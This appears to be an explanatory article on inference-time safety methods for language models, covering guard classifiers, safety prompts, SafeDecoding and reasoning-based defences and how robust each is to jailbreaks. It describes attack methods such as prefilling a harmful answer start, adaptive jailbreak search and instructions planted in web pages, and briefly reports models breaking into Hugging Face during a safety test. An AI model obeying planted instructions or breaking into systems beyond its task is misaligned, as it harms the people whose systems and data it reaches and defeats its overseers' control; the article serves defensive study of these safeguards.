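# Inference-time safety methods for language models and how to test their robustness

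## What inference-time safety methods do and why they need rigorous testing

A language model is a program that continues text. Companies build chatbots, coding agents and advice services on these models, but the same models can also produce text that helps someone do harm, such as working code for breaking into a computer network. Inference means running a trained model, as opposed to training it. Inference-time safety methods restrict harmful output at this stage, without changing the model itself. For example, a developer can put a safety instruction at the start of every conversation, or have a second model screen each answer before the user sees it.

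A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful output. A jailbreak is an input strategy that gets the model to give that output anyway. Most of the difficulty in this field is finding out how well safeguards withstand jailbreaks. Knowing how a model arrives at an answer helps with this.

### From probabilities to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one in the sequence. Let x stand for all the text the model receives and y for an answer made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on up to y_T. The probability of the whole answer is then a product:

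p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

If the three tokens of a short answer have probabilities 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5, each computed given the tokens before it, the whole answer has probability 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.27. Turning these probabilities into text is called decoding, and the system usually does it by sampling. It draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the sequence, computes new probabilities and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end.

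Because of sampling, a model can give different answers to the same request, so its safety on that request is a matter of probability. If a request has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, someone who sends it a hundred times has a 63% chance of getting at least one, assuming the answers are sampled independently (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, a developer trains the model to predict the next token on a large body of text. The resulting base model has no particular tendency to refuse anything. Post-training then adjusts the weights so that the model follows instructions and declines some requests. This makes harmful answers less probable, but it doesn't reduce their probability to zero for every x. Jailbreaking is in effect searching for an x where that probability is still high. The weights stay fixed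 at inference, but a developer can still change x itself, how the model computes the probabilities from x, or which y reaches the user.

### One request through a running system

Suppose a parent asks a pharmacy's chatbot how much of a painkiller a child may take. The pharmacy's software can first pass the question to a guard classifier, a separate model that labels requests or answers as allowed or harmful. If the label is "allowed", the software assembles the context from the pharmacy's standing instructions, the conversation so far, perhaps a page from a drug reference, and the question. A safeguard can add text to this context, such as a rule about when to send people to a doctor. Both steps require access only to the text.

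The model then turns the context into activations, which are vectors of numbers computed for each token at each layer. A developer can read them with a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise signs of a harmful exchange, or add a vector to them to push the model towards refusal. Both methods require access to the weights and control of the machine that runs them. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute token probabilities, which a decoding method can raise or lower before the system samples a token. This requires access to the probabilities and some control over sampling. The system may also generate several complete answers and keep the one with the highest score from a reward model, which rates each answer for quality or safety. This requires only text access, but generating the extra answers takes more computation. Finally, a guard classifier can check the chosen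 answer before the parent sees it.

The survey *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) similarly divides the methods into three tiers. External controls act around the model, internal manipulations act inside it, and a third tier coordinates several models that check or debate one another's output. The survey uses "inference-time" more broadly than is usual, since it includes unlearning and pruning, which remove knowledge or components from a trained model and so can change its weights. It also lists decoding among the external controls that work on proprietary models available only through an API (the interface through which outside software sends requests to the model), but this is true only if the API exposes token probabilities. *Safety Context Injection* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) lists the need for such access among the limits of existing runtime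 defences and proposes a method that doesn't require it.

This method also combines two intervention points, an input check and a change to the context. A defender program, which needs only text, examines the request x before the protected model receives it. If the defender judges the request to be high-risk, it returns a standard refusal. Otherwise, it writes a short safety report R and places it before the request, and the protected model answers the combined text.

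### Why developers act at inference, and what it costs

Changing a model's weights is slow and expensive. A developer who learns of a new jailbreak can change an instruction or a classifier's threshold the same day, whereas another round of post-training requires computation and retesting everything else the model does. Many of those who deploy models could not retrain them at all. Xu and colleagues note that a company with only API access to a model cannot adjust the model's weights.

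Policies also change over time and differ from place to place. One model may serve a hospital and a children's homework site under different national laws, and a single set of trained behaviors will fit none of these uses exactly. The survey adds that inference-time controls are often easier to audit, because some guard systems record a risk score and the policy applied for each request. It also acknowledges that these controls are brittle without a well-trained model underneath and that guards remain vulnerable to jailbreaks that adapt to them, so safety training and inference-time controls complement each other.

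One drawback of these methods is that they add delay and computation. An input check delays the start of the answer, and if an output check waits for the complete answer, the user sees nothing until the check finishes. Generating eight answers and choosing one takes roughly eight times as much computation as generating a single answer, while an added instruction adds a few tokens to every request, including harmless ones. Because of this trade-off, Xu and colleagues built two versions of their defender. One classifies the request in a single pass, and the other is an agent that calls several analysis tools in a loop before it writes its report. The agent suits long or disguised requests but uses more time and tokens.

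The remaining drawback is that safety methods can refuse legitimate requests. Measuring this requires an error rate for legitimate requests as well as one for attacks. The table gives invented counts for a test of one safeguarded system.

| Requests in the test | Got the content asked for | Refused or blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| Legitimate | 970 | 30 | 1,000 |

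The attack success rate is 10 out of 200, or 5%, and the false refusal rate is 30 out of 1,000, or 3%. Both are needed to judge the system, because one that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero.

The success rate also depends on whether testers count attempts or requests. If they try each of 200 harmful requests ten times, and 20 of the 2,000 attempts succeed, spread over ten different requests, the rate is 1% per attempt and 5% per request. Both figures are correct, and studies report both under the same name.

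Small error rates can also affect many people. Suppose the system in the table receives a million requests, one in a thousand of them harmful. At the same rates, it stops 950 harmful requests and lets 50 through, but it also turns away 29,970 legitimate ones, about 32 for each harmful request it stops. A developer who sees those figures will want to loosen the safeguard, but whether that is wise depends on how much damage the 50 harmful requests it lets through can do.

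### What the safeguards have to hold back

The damage a single success can do has grown quickly, and the clearest recent evidence concerns computer attacks. The AI Security Institute, a UK government research body, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a range called The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended network. The model finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

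The institute then built harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 1 December 2026) reports results on the hardest, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The institute worked on it for five months with the security firm SpecterOps, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, with medians of 15.4 hours and $168 of model use. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, broke in on all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

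The institute ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, and it states that the results do not reflect public deployment. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the range was also easier than a real company, because no security team was watching the network and a setup error gave the model a head start. The results therefore indicate how much a jailbreak would help an attacker, but they give no attack success rate for the safeguarded product. Someone who had removed every safeguard from GPT-5.6 Sol would still have failed on Zero Energy, but with either Astra model they could have expected to get in for a few hundred dollars. An attack success rate that was tolerable for the older model may therefore be far too high for the newer ones.

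Other measurements also show an improvement, though not of the same size. The security company Irregular compared the same two generations on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on hard challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, and that neither model solved any challenge in the top class.

Developers cannot easily leave cyber-attack skill out of a model. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute thinks this skill increasingly comes as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomous work, which is the progress customers pay for. If the skill stays in the model, safeguards have to distinguish harmful uses from legitimate ones. When early tests of an Astra model left OpenAI unable to rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability,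 OpenAI said it had scaled up robustness testing of its safeguards.

### When fewer people check the answers

The second reason for rigorous testing is that AI systems are taking over decisions that a professional used to approve one by one. In October 2026, Utah allowed an AI system from the company Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The stakes are modest because the system covers only adults, excludes severe acne and doesn't prescribe oral drugs. The pilot is instructive because it withdraws human review in stages, which *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient gets it. For the next 500, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterward,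 each day. After that, physicians review a weekly sample.

In the first stage, the physician is an output check who can stop a mistake. In the second, the physician can only correct a mistake afterward, and in the third, the physician may never see it. From the second stage on, only the automated restrictions can prevent mistakes, chiefly the rule that the system may select only from preapproved treatments. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. If the true figure were exactly 96%, and each of the 500 patients in the second stage received one recommendation, a clinician would disagree with about 20 of them. Disagreement doesn't necessarily mean harm, and it may matter very little for an acne cream, but the same rate would be more concerning for a drug with a narrow safe dose.

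A physician's judgement is also an imperfect standard to test against. Utah had earlier let the company Doctronic test using AI to renew existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the first reviewing physician agreed with the AI's recommendation to renew 91% of the time, but at least one of two reviewers found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. Some of the system's apparent errors were therefore disagreements between physicians.

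The state's contract with Nolla, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), runs for twelve months. It requires the company to follow the safeguards and testing protocols in its proposal, bars it from disclaiming liability for medical harm in its terms of service, and states that Utah does not endorse the technology. Utah is also drafting a general law. The draft of 24 November counts a review as meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates the specific output before it reaches the patient, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), so only the first of Nolla's three stages could qualify.

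### Less time to test

Outside testers say they are getting less time for this kind of testing. In July 2026, some told the news site Axios that they now had days to test a model before its release, down from weeks. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, researchers often share a single access point with a usage cap, which they reach before they can finish a large evaluation. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation organisation METR, attributed these problems to companies giving access voluntarily, which means testers have to "stay on their good side".

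Testing before a release can be limited to a few days. Constantin dates the Zero Energy test of GPT-6.2 Astra to 10 to 13 November, shortly before the release. Only about six runs of median length fit into four days one after another, so a tester can complete twelve only by running several at once, which a capped, shared access point may not allow. Tests of safeguards need even more time, because an attacker who adapts to a safeguard goes through many rounds of trial and revision, and a tester imitating one must do the same. A short test will tend to make the safeguard look stronger than it is, and whoever decides on the release then relies on that result.

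Some evaluators want testing to happen earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that a capable misaligned model could already do damage during training or internal tests. Axios cited an incident from the week before its report, in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety test.

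## Instructions, examples and reasoning in the model's context

A developer who cannot change a model's weights can still choose the text in its context. Placing a safety text s before a request x changes the distribution over responses y from p(y | x) to p(y | s, x). The weights stay the same, but the model computes its activations and token probabilities from a different sequence.

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how far the added text can move the answer. If one treats the model's probabilities as a single joint distribution over documents, then

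odds of refusal given s and x = odds of refusal given x × p(s | x, refusal) / p(s | x, compliance)

Suppose a model refuses a request 20% of the time, so the odds of refusal are 1 to 4. If the safety text is twelve times as likely to accompany a refusal as a compliant answer, the odds rise to 3 to 1 and the model refuses 75% of the time. The same text would raise a 1% refusal rate to only about 11%. Real models follow this rule loosely, since post-training also trains them to follow instructions, but the rule helps explain why the same text can protect some models much better than others.

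The added text doesn't have to change many tokens. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had the post-trained model Llama-2-7b-chat answer 1,000 requests and checked how its base model ranked each token of the answers. The base model ranked the chat model's token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The two models differed mostly on stylistic words and words that introduce a refusal or a warning, and they differed most near the start of an answer. Because each token depends on the ones before it, added text that makes the model likely to start a refusal also makes it likely to finish one.

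### Worked examples for a base model

Lin and colleagues then tried to make a base model act as an assistant without further training. They placed a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and three example questions with well-structured answers before each request. One of the questions asked for help in hurting someone, and its answer explained the ethical problem and gave constructive advice instead. The prefix was 1,011 tokens long. ChatGPT graded the safety of responses to 200 harmful requests, and GPT-4 graded the helpfulness of responses to 800 ordinary ones, both on a scale from 1 to 5.

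| Model and added text | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b, question template only | 1.57 | 3.05 |
| Llama-2-7b, plain examples | 1.97 | 3.32 |
| Llama-2-7b, examples retrieved for each request | 2.17 | 3.98 |
| Llama-2-7b, system prompt and three styled examples | 4.29 | 4.22 |
| Llama-2-7b, system prompt and eight styled examples | 4.97 | 4.08 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat (post-trained) | 5.00 | 4.10 |

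Examples alone did little for safety, even when a search program picked them to resemble the request. With the larger Llama-2-70b, the system prompt and a single example about renewable energy raised safety from 1.50 to 4.88. The base model could evidently already produce careful answers, and describing a careful assistant was enough to make them likely. Going from three examples to eight made the smaller model safer but lowered its scores on everything else and doubled the length of the prefix. A fixed prefix adds little computation, however, because the system can compute its activations once and reuse them for every request.

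These scores measure how the models handle openly harmful requests, which are an easier test than jailbreaks because nobody designed the 200 requests to defeat the prefix.

### Reminders around the request

Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of that kind in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*. Their self-reminder puts two sentences before the user's request and one after it, all telling the model to answer responsibly. They combined 58 jailbreaks from a public website with 10 harmful instructions and measured the share of attempts that succeeded. The last column of the table is calculated from their averages.

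| Model | Attack success without reminder | With reminder | Increase in the odds of resisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 67.2% | 19.3% | 8.5 times |
| GPT-4 | 20.0% | 4.7% | 5.1 times |
| Llama-2 | 14.2% | 5.0% | 3.2 times |
| Vicuna | 86.7% | 69.6% | 2.8 times |

Vicuna's developers had fine-tuned it without much emphasis on values, and Xie and colleagues conclude that a reminder works only if training has already given the model values to be reminded of. That seems too strong, because the reminder improved Vicuna's odds of resisting an attack almost as much as Llama-2's. But Vicuna's odds started so low that most attacks still succeeded, so a developer cannot make a weakly trained model safe against jailbreaks with a three-sentence reminder.

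The comparison between models is also uneven, because the researchers kept only jailbreaks that had succeeded more than 20% of the time against undefended ChatGPT. This raises ChatGPT's jailbreak success rate without the defence and leaves it more room to improve. On a standard set of language tasks, ChatGPT did about as well with the reminder as without it. The main jailbreak test was static, though, and prompting defences do much worse once attackers adapt to them.

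Researchers now use the self-reminder as a baseline for newer defences, but the comparison is not always fair. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) applies the 2023 wording, which addresses the model as ChatGPT, to diffusion language models. These are a different type of model that refines many tokens of an answer over several passes. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) uses the same name for a procedure in which the model comments on its previous answer and adds the comment to later prompts. Two methods that both outperform "self-reminder" may therefore have been compared with different defences.

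### A risk report for each request

A fixed reminder contains no information about the specific request. In Safety Context Injection, a separate defender program supplies this information in a short report placed before the request, or blocks the request. In the one-pass version, a guard classifier called Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B labels the request as safe, controversial or unsafe and names the kinds of risk. The software refuses unsafe requests and otherwise writes the label and risks into a fixed template. In the agent version, a larger model chooses at each step whether to call another tool or stop. The tools identify the people and things mentioned, match known jailbreak patterns and run existing classifiers. The agent then writes up its analysis and recommends blocking, flagging or allowing the request. Flagged requests still reach the protected model.

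Xu and colleagues tested four protected models against five families of jailbreaks on two sets of harmful requests. The table shows their results for the final answers of one reasoning model, Qwen3-Thinking, on the AdvBench set. The means are simple averages over the five families.

| Defender | Mean report length (tokens) | Mean attack success | Range across families |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89% | 75–100% |
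| One-pass guard | 28 | 54% | 20–70% |
| Agent using DeepSeek-V3.2 | 284 | 25% | 1–54% |
| Agent using GPT-OSS-20B | 187 | 29% | 15–50% |

The agents did better than the one-pass guard on average, but every defender let through at least half of the attacks from the family that was hardest to stop. The better agent varied by attack. On DeepSeek-R1, another of the protected models, the GPT-OSS agent reduced the success rate of an attack aimed at the model's reasoning from 93% to 24%, while the DeepSeek agent reduced it only to 54%.

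The success rates can overstate harm because the software counted every answer without a refusal or safety phrase as a successful attack. A judge model also rated harm from 1 to 5, with 1 for a refusal or a safe redirection. In one family, 82% of undefended attacks on Qwen3-Thinking counted as successes, but the mean harm rating was 1.00. Almost none of those answers can have been harmful, so cutting the rate to 20% prevented little harm. There is much better evidence that the method works from a different family, where the mean rating of DeepSeek-R1's answers fell from 4.19 to 1.28 with the one-pass guard and to about 1.0 with either agent.

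The injected text's contribution is less clear. The defended rates combine requests that the defender blocked with requests that the protected model answered after receiving a report, and a plain input filter could have blocked the first group. Xu and colleagues also give no false refusal rate for ordinary users, although avoiding needless refusals is one reason to write a report instead of blocking.

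A wrong report from a guard may even do harm. In one case, a request related to identity theft looked like teaching material. The one-pass guard labelled it safe, and the protected model praised the material and suggested improvements. When the DeepSeek agent flagged the same request, the model answered cautiously. The GPT-OSS agent blocked the request.

### Changing the embeddings and keeping the words

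A model looks up a vector for each token, called the token's embedding, before its first layer. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) adjusts these embeddings without changing the request's words. Let X be the matrix of a request's embeddings and Φ(X) the harm score of the model's answer. OpenAI's moderation service rates the answer from 0 to 1 in 13 categories of harm, and Φ(X) is the highest rating.

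If the score is below 0.1, the program leaves the request as it is. Otherwise it adds small random noise U₁ to U_N to the embeddings, has the model answer each noisy version and scores the answers. From these scores it estimates the direction in which harm increases:

g = (1/N) × Σ [(Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)) / μ] × Uᵢ

Here μ sets the size of the noise. The noise has a positive weight in g if the noisy version scores higher than the original, and a negative weight if it scores lower. The program moves X a fixed distance in the direction opposite to g, keeps the result within a set angle of the original embeddings and checks the new answer. It repeats this up to ten times. Eight noisy versions per step were enough in the tests. Each vector changes so little that it stays closest to its original token, so the request still reads the same.

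On 2,000 jailbreak prompts from the WildJailbreak benchmark, the moderation service flagged 218 of Llama 3.1-8B's answers without the method and none with it. The number of flagged answers also fell to zero for GPT-OSS-20B (from 17), Phi-3.5-mini (from 126) and Qwen3-14B (from 165). For Gemma 3-1B, the smallest model, it fell from 278 to 59. Three other defences tried on Llama left between 85 and 199 flagged answers. The adjustment took about 12 seconds per prompt for Llama and 28 for Qwen3-14B.

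These zeros are less impressive than they look, because the program optimises the moderation score, uses it to decide when to stop, and is then judged by it. The other three defences did not optimise against that score. For the four models with no remaining flags, the highest score on the jailbreak prompts was between 0.098 and 0.100, right where the program stops. A developer who withheld every answer scoring 0.1 or more would also get no flags, without generating any additional answers.

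Unlike withholding, this method could still give the user a useful answer, but the study doesn't measure usefulness. On 210 harmless prompts with unusual framing, it shows only that mean harm scores did not rise. The tests also cut each answer off at 128 tokens, so they could miss harm that appears later. Having a different grader score full answers for both harm and usefulness would resolve much of this uncertainty.

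Access also limits the method, because customers who use a model only through an API usually cannot edit its embeddings. Saglam and Kalogerias acknowledge that the method amplifies a model's existing safety training and cannot fully replace it, which fits the results for both Gemma and Vicuna.

### Reasoning over written rules

A model can also write the additional text itself. A reasoning model first generates a reasoning chain r and then an answer based on both the request and the chain, so the probability of an answer is a sum over possible chains:

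p(y | x) = Σ p(r | x) × p(y | x, r)

A safeguard can work on the model's reasoning, r, for example by making the model compare its plan with a specification, a written list of rules for the application. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this test-time deliberation in *Reasoning over Boundaries*. Their method, Align3, has three steps. The model first reasons about how to satisfy the rules on helpfulness and format. Near the end of the reasoning, the software inserts the safety rules and the model revises its plan. The model then checks the plan against all the rules before answering.

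For the test, they wrote 103 rules for five applications, including children's stories and health education, and collected 1,000 unsafe and 500 safe prompts. They disguised the unsafe prompts with tactics taken from real conversations. An answer that breaks any safety rule scores 0. Any other answer scores 0.3 + 0.7b, where b is the share of the relevant helpfulness rules that it satisfies. A safe answer that meets seven out of ten such rules therefore scores 0.79, and a safe but useless refusal still scores 0.3. All the methods had the rules in the prompt from the start. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

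| Method | Tokens per answer | Answers breaking no safety rule | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 946 | 64.3% | 51.0% |
| Ordinary reasoning | 1,550 | 70.0% | 57.3% |
| Longer reasoning, no added guidance | 1,837 | 70.1% | 57.3% |
| Align3 | 1,832 | 76.4% | 62.9% |
| Fifteen rounds of self-revision | 37,626 | 67.2% | 58.0% |

Longer reasoning and Align3 used almost the same number of tokens, but only Align3 improved on ordinary reasoning. The content of the reasoning evidently mattered more here than its length. Self-revision used about twenty times as many tokens as Align3 but produced a smaller gain, and on the weaker Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it lowered the combined score from 44.5% to 35.2%.

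Even with Align3, nearly a quarter of answers broke a safety rule. The scores also depend heavily on one model, GPT-4.1, which refined the rules, generated many of the unsafe prompts and graded the answers. However, Zhang and colleagues checked its grading against human judgements.

### When more reasoning helps and when it harms

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made the case for longer reasoning as a general defence in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They varied how much o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned, without training the models against the attacks. Many of their tasks had a rule that made the right answer clear. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. In another, it had to answer a question using a web page where the attacker had inserted instructions. Stronger attacks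 succeeded more often, but for a given attack the success rate often fell towards zero as reasoning increased.

They also had forty human red-teamers attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. The red-teamers needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, compared with 22.6 at the highest. The three levels between them ranged from 15.6 to 16.8 with no steady trend. When the researchers retried successful prompts at the other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

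For misuse requests, longer reasoning helped against a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks but made little difference against an attacking program that could revise its request up to 25 times. The program succeeded within a few attempts at every reasoning level tested. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this mainly to ambiguity. The program often found a version of the request that the model's policy arguably allowed, but the grader still counted the answer as harmful. If that is right, many of the successes were disagreements about what the policy allowed, which longer reasoning cannot resolve.

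Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the experiment on 12 open-source models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set a reasoning budget of between 100 and 16,000 tokens and forced each model to stop or continue reasoning to meet it. When they judged only the final answer, they largely confirmed the earlier findings. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of the instructions planted in its input at the smallest budget and about 75% at the largest. Its success rate at protecting a secret given in its instructions rose from about 60% to 80%. Longer reasoning made almost no difference on harmful requests.

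The result reversed when they also counted what appeared in the reasoning. For one 14-billion-parameter model, robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as the budget grew. On harmful requests, the reasoning models' robustness fell by 20 to 40 percentage points. This is partly because a longer chain is more likely to contain a token that the attacker wants. If each token has a probability of at least p of being one, a chain of L tokens has a probability of at least 1 − (1 − p)^L of containing one. With p at one in ten thousand, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

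| Condition | Zaremba and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rule, only the final answer counts | Attack success often falls towards zero | Robustness generally rises |
| Harmful requests, only the final answer counts | Gains against known jailbreaks, little against a program that revises its requests | No clear change |
| Attacker can read the reasoning | Not measured | Robustness falls |
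| Model can call tools while reasoning | Not measured | Robustness falls, in one model from 100% to about 87% |

The two studies therefore disagree more about what an attacker can reach than about how models behave. Whether the fall in the third row matters depends on the attacker's aim. Wu and colleagues point out that someone who plants instructions usually wants to change the final answer, so a slip in the reasoning may do no harm. A leaked password or usable instructions for a crime are harmful wherever they appear. If the model can call tools while it reasons, a planted instruction can also take effect before the model gives a final answer to check. However, the researchers only simulated such calls, using models without built-in tools.

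Hiding the reasoning from users reduces the exposure but doesn't remove it. Wu and colleagues cite a public contest in which participants extracted hidden reasoning from both o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times, in fewer than 8,000 attempts. The final answer can also be more harmful than the reasoning. In one test of DeepSeek-R1, Xu and colleagues found a mean harm rating of 4.19 for the final answers and 3.28 for the reasoning. A developer who wants to know what a model might disclose has to examine both, for instance by running classifiers on the reasoning.

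The benefit also depends on the model's initial robustness and the attacker's access. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that additional reasoning helps most in models that are already robust. According to the paper, the gains reported by Zaremba and colleagues fade when attackers can send images as well as text, or can use the model's gradients, which requires access to its weights. The paper argues that reasoning can still help in those cases if the model starts out robust enough. Zaremba and colleagues had already found that an attacker who had access to the weights and could choose embeddings freely soon succeeded almost every time.

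### One channel for rules and attacks

An application joins the developer's rules, any retrieved documents and the user's request into one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, but they are tokens too, and whether the model gives the rules priority depends on its training. A well-written database program passes a user's input separately from the command, so the input cannot run as a command. An ordinary language model has no such barrier because it computes each next token from the whole sequence, and hostile text can shift the probabilities just as a safety instruction can.

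Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions for safe behavior: the model can tell these parts apart, a specification exists, the model knows it, and the model can apply it to unfamiliar cases. Their experiments concern only the last condition. Wu and colleagues' results show how much the first one matters. At the largest reasoning budget, QwQ-32B still followed about a quarter of the planted instructions, even though its prompt told it not to.

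The more elaborate methods have the same problem. Xu and colleagues put delimiters around the defender's report so that the protected model treats it as information from the system, but the model must still weigh the report against the request that follows. The attacker's text can also affect the model's reasoning, because the model reads that text while it reasons. Zaremba and colleagues found that, at all but the lowest reasoning setting, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in the typical case. In some of those cases the model had become stuck in unproductive loops, and in some attacks the hostile text had led it to reason about something unrelated to the rules.

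Xu and colleagues describe two attempts to build the missing barrier. StruQ sends trusted instructions and untrusted data to the model in separate, structured fields, and Instructional Segment Embedding encodes the priority of each passage in the model's architecture. Both generally require specialised training or changes to the model, so a developer who controls only the context cannot add them.

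## Changing next-token probabilities during generation

A developer who controls decoding can make a refusal more likely without relying on the model to follow an added instruction. Most such methods change only the first few tokens of an answer, because refusal training affects those tokens most.

### Why the first tokens matter

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) named this pattern shallow safety alignment. The researchers compared Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-IT with their base models on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests. Both chat models began more than 96% of their answers with one of a few stock refusal phrases. The base models had no refusal training, but they could evidently finish a refusal that someone else had started. When the researchers began the base models' answers with one of these phrases, the share of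 harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama, depending on the phrase, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma.

They also measured how much post-training had changed the model at each position in an answer, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p_chat(v) × log [p_chat(v) / p_base(v)]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and both models receive the same request and the same preceding tokens. D is zero where the two models agree completely. On a set of harmful answers, D was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that. A chat model that is partway into a harmful answer therefore continues it much as its base model would. As the researchers supplied more of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%.

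An attacker needs control over decoding to write the start of the model's answer. Anyone with the weights has this control, and some commercial interfaces also offer it. Attackers who can only send text can get a similar effect by searching for a request that makes the model likely to start its answer by complying.

Qi and colleagues trace the pattern to the training data. People who write example answers rarely write one that starts harmful and then turns into a refusal. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and once these reliably open with a refusal, the model is almost never penalised for what it would have written after a harmful opening.

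*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical reason. In supervised training, the push on the correct token's raw score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.1, the push is 0.9. If a later word has a probability of 0.98 because it follows naturally from the words before it, the push is only 0.02. With these numbers, training would mostly change the opening. The real effect is weaker, since the later probabilities measured in two Llama base models were around 0.5. That would slow learning at later positions but wouldn't stop it, so the gaps in the training data probably matter too.

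### The same weakness later in an answer

In *Inference-Time Vulnerability Beyond Shallow Safety*, Park and Kim (2026) argue that the weakness at the start of a response is a special case of a broader one. They found that inserting a few tokens at any step of generation can substantially change how safely the model continues. Lyu and colleagues found the same effect when they inserted short harmful passages into refusals, even after a long stretch of refusal. These results fit the observation by Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, that safety training barely changes the later positions in a response.

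Such insertions require control of the running model, so they mainly threaten models with open weights. They also show that a model can begin to refuse and still go on to comply. Both teams respond by training models to recover partway through an answer, which changes the weights. If a decoding method stops after a few tokens, a model with this weakness generates the rest of the answer on its own.

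### SafeDecoding step by step

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found in *SafeDecoding* that words that begin a refusal often stay among the most probable next tokens even when a jailbreak succeeds. Their method makes those words more probable using a second model, a safety-tuned copy of the first. They collected the original model's answers to 36 harmful requests, kept the ones that GPT-4 identified as refusals, and fine-tuned the copy on them. The original model's weights stay the same, and the two models run side by side.

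For each of the first m tokens of an answer, the software does the following:

1. It gets the next-token probabilities from both models.
2. It takes the k most probable tokens from each model and keeps those that appear on both lists, increasing k until at least c tokens remain.
3. It gives each remaining token x the score p_new(x) = p_model(x) + α[p_safe(x) − p_model(x)].
4. It rescales the scores so that they add up to 1, and chooses a token.

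After m tokens, the original model continues alone. Xu and colleagues set m to 2, c to 5 and α to 3.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, c is 2, and a jailbreak has made "Certainly" the most probable opening.

| Token | Model | Safety-tuned copy | Score, α = 0.5 | New probability | Score, α = 3 | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.375 | 41% | −0.75 | 7% |
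| Sorry | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 59% | 1.80 | 93% |
| Well | 0.10 | 0.05 | – | 0% | – | 0% |

The models' first choices differ, so k = 1 gives no shared token. With k = 2, both lists contain "Certainly" and "Sorry", and "Well" drops out. At α = 0.5 the two scores sum to 0.925, and dividing each by that sum gives the new probabilities. At α = 3 one score is negative, so dividing by the sum would give a negative probability. The table instead uses softmax, a common alternative that replaces each score s with eˢ before dividing. A system that always picks the highest score would choose "Sorry" at both values of α.

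On a harmless request the two models should largely agree, so the difference in step 3 is close to zero and the original probabilities hardly change. This holds only if the copy has not also learned to refuse harmless requests.

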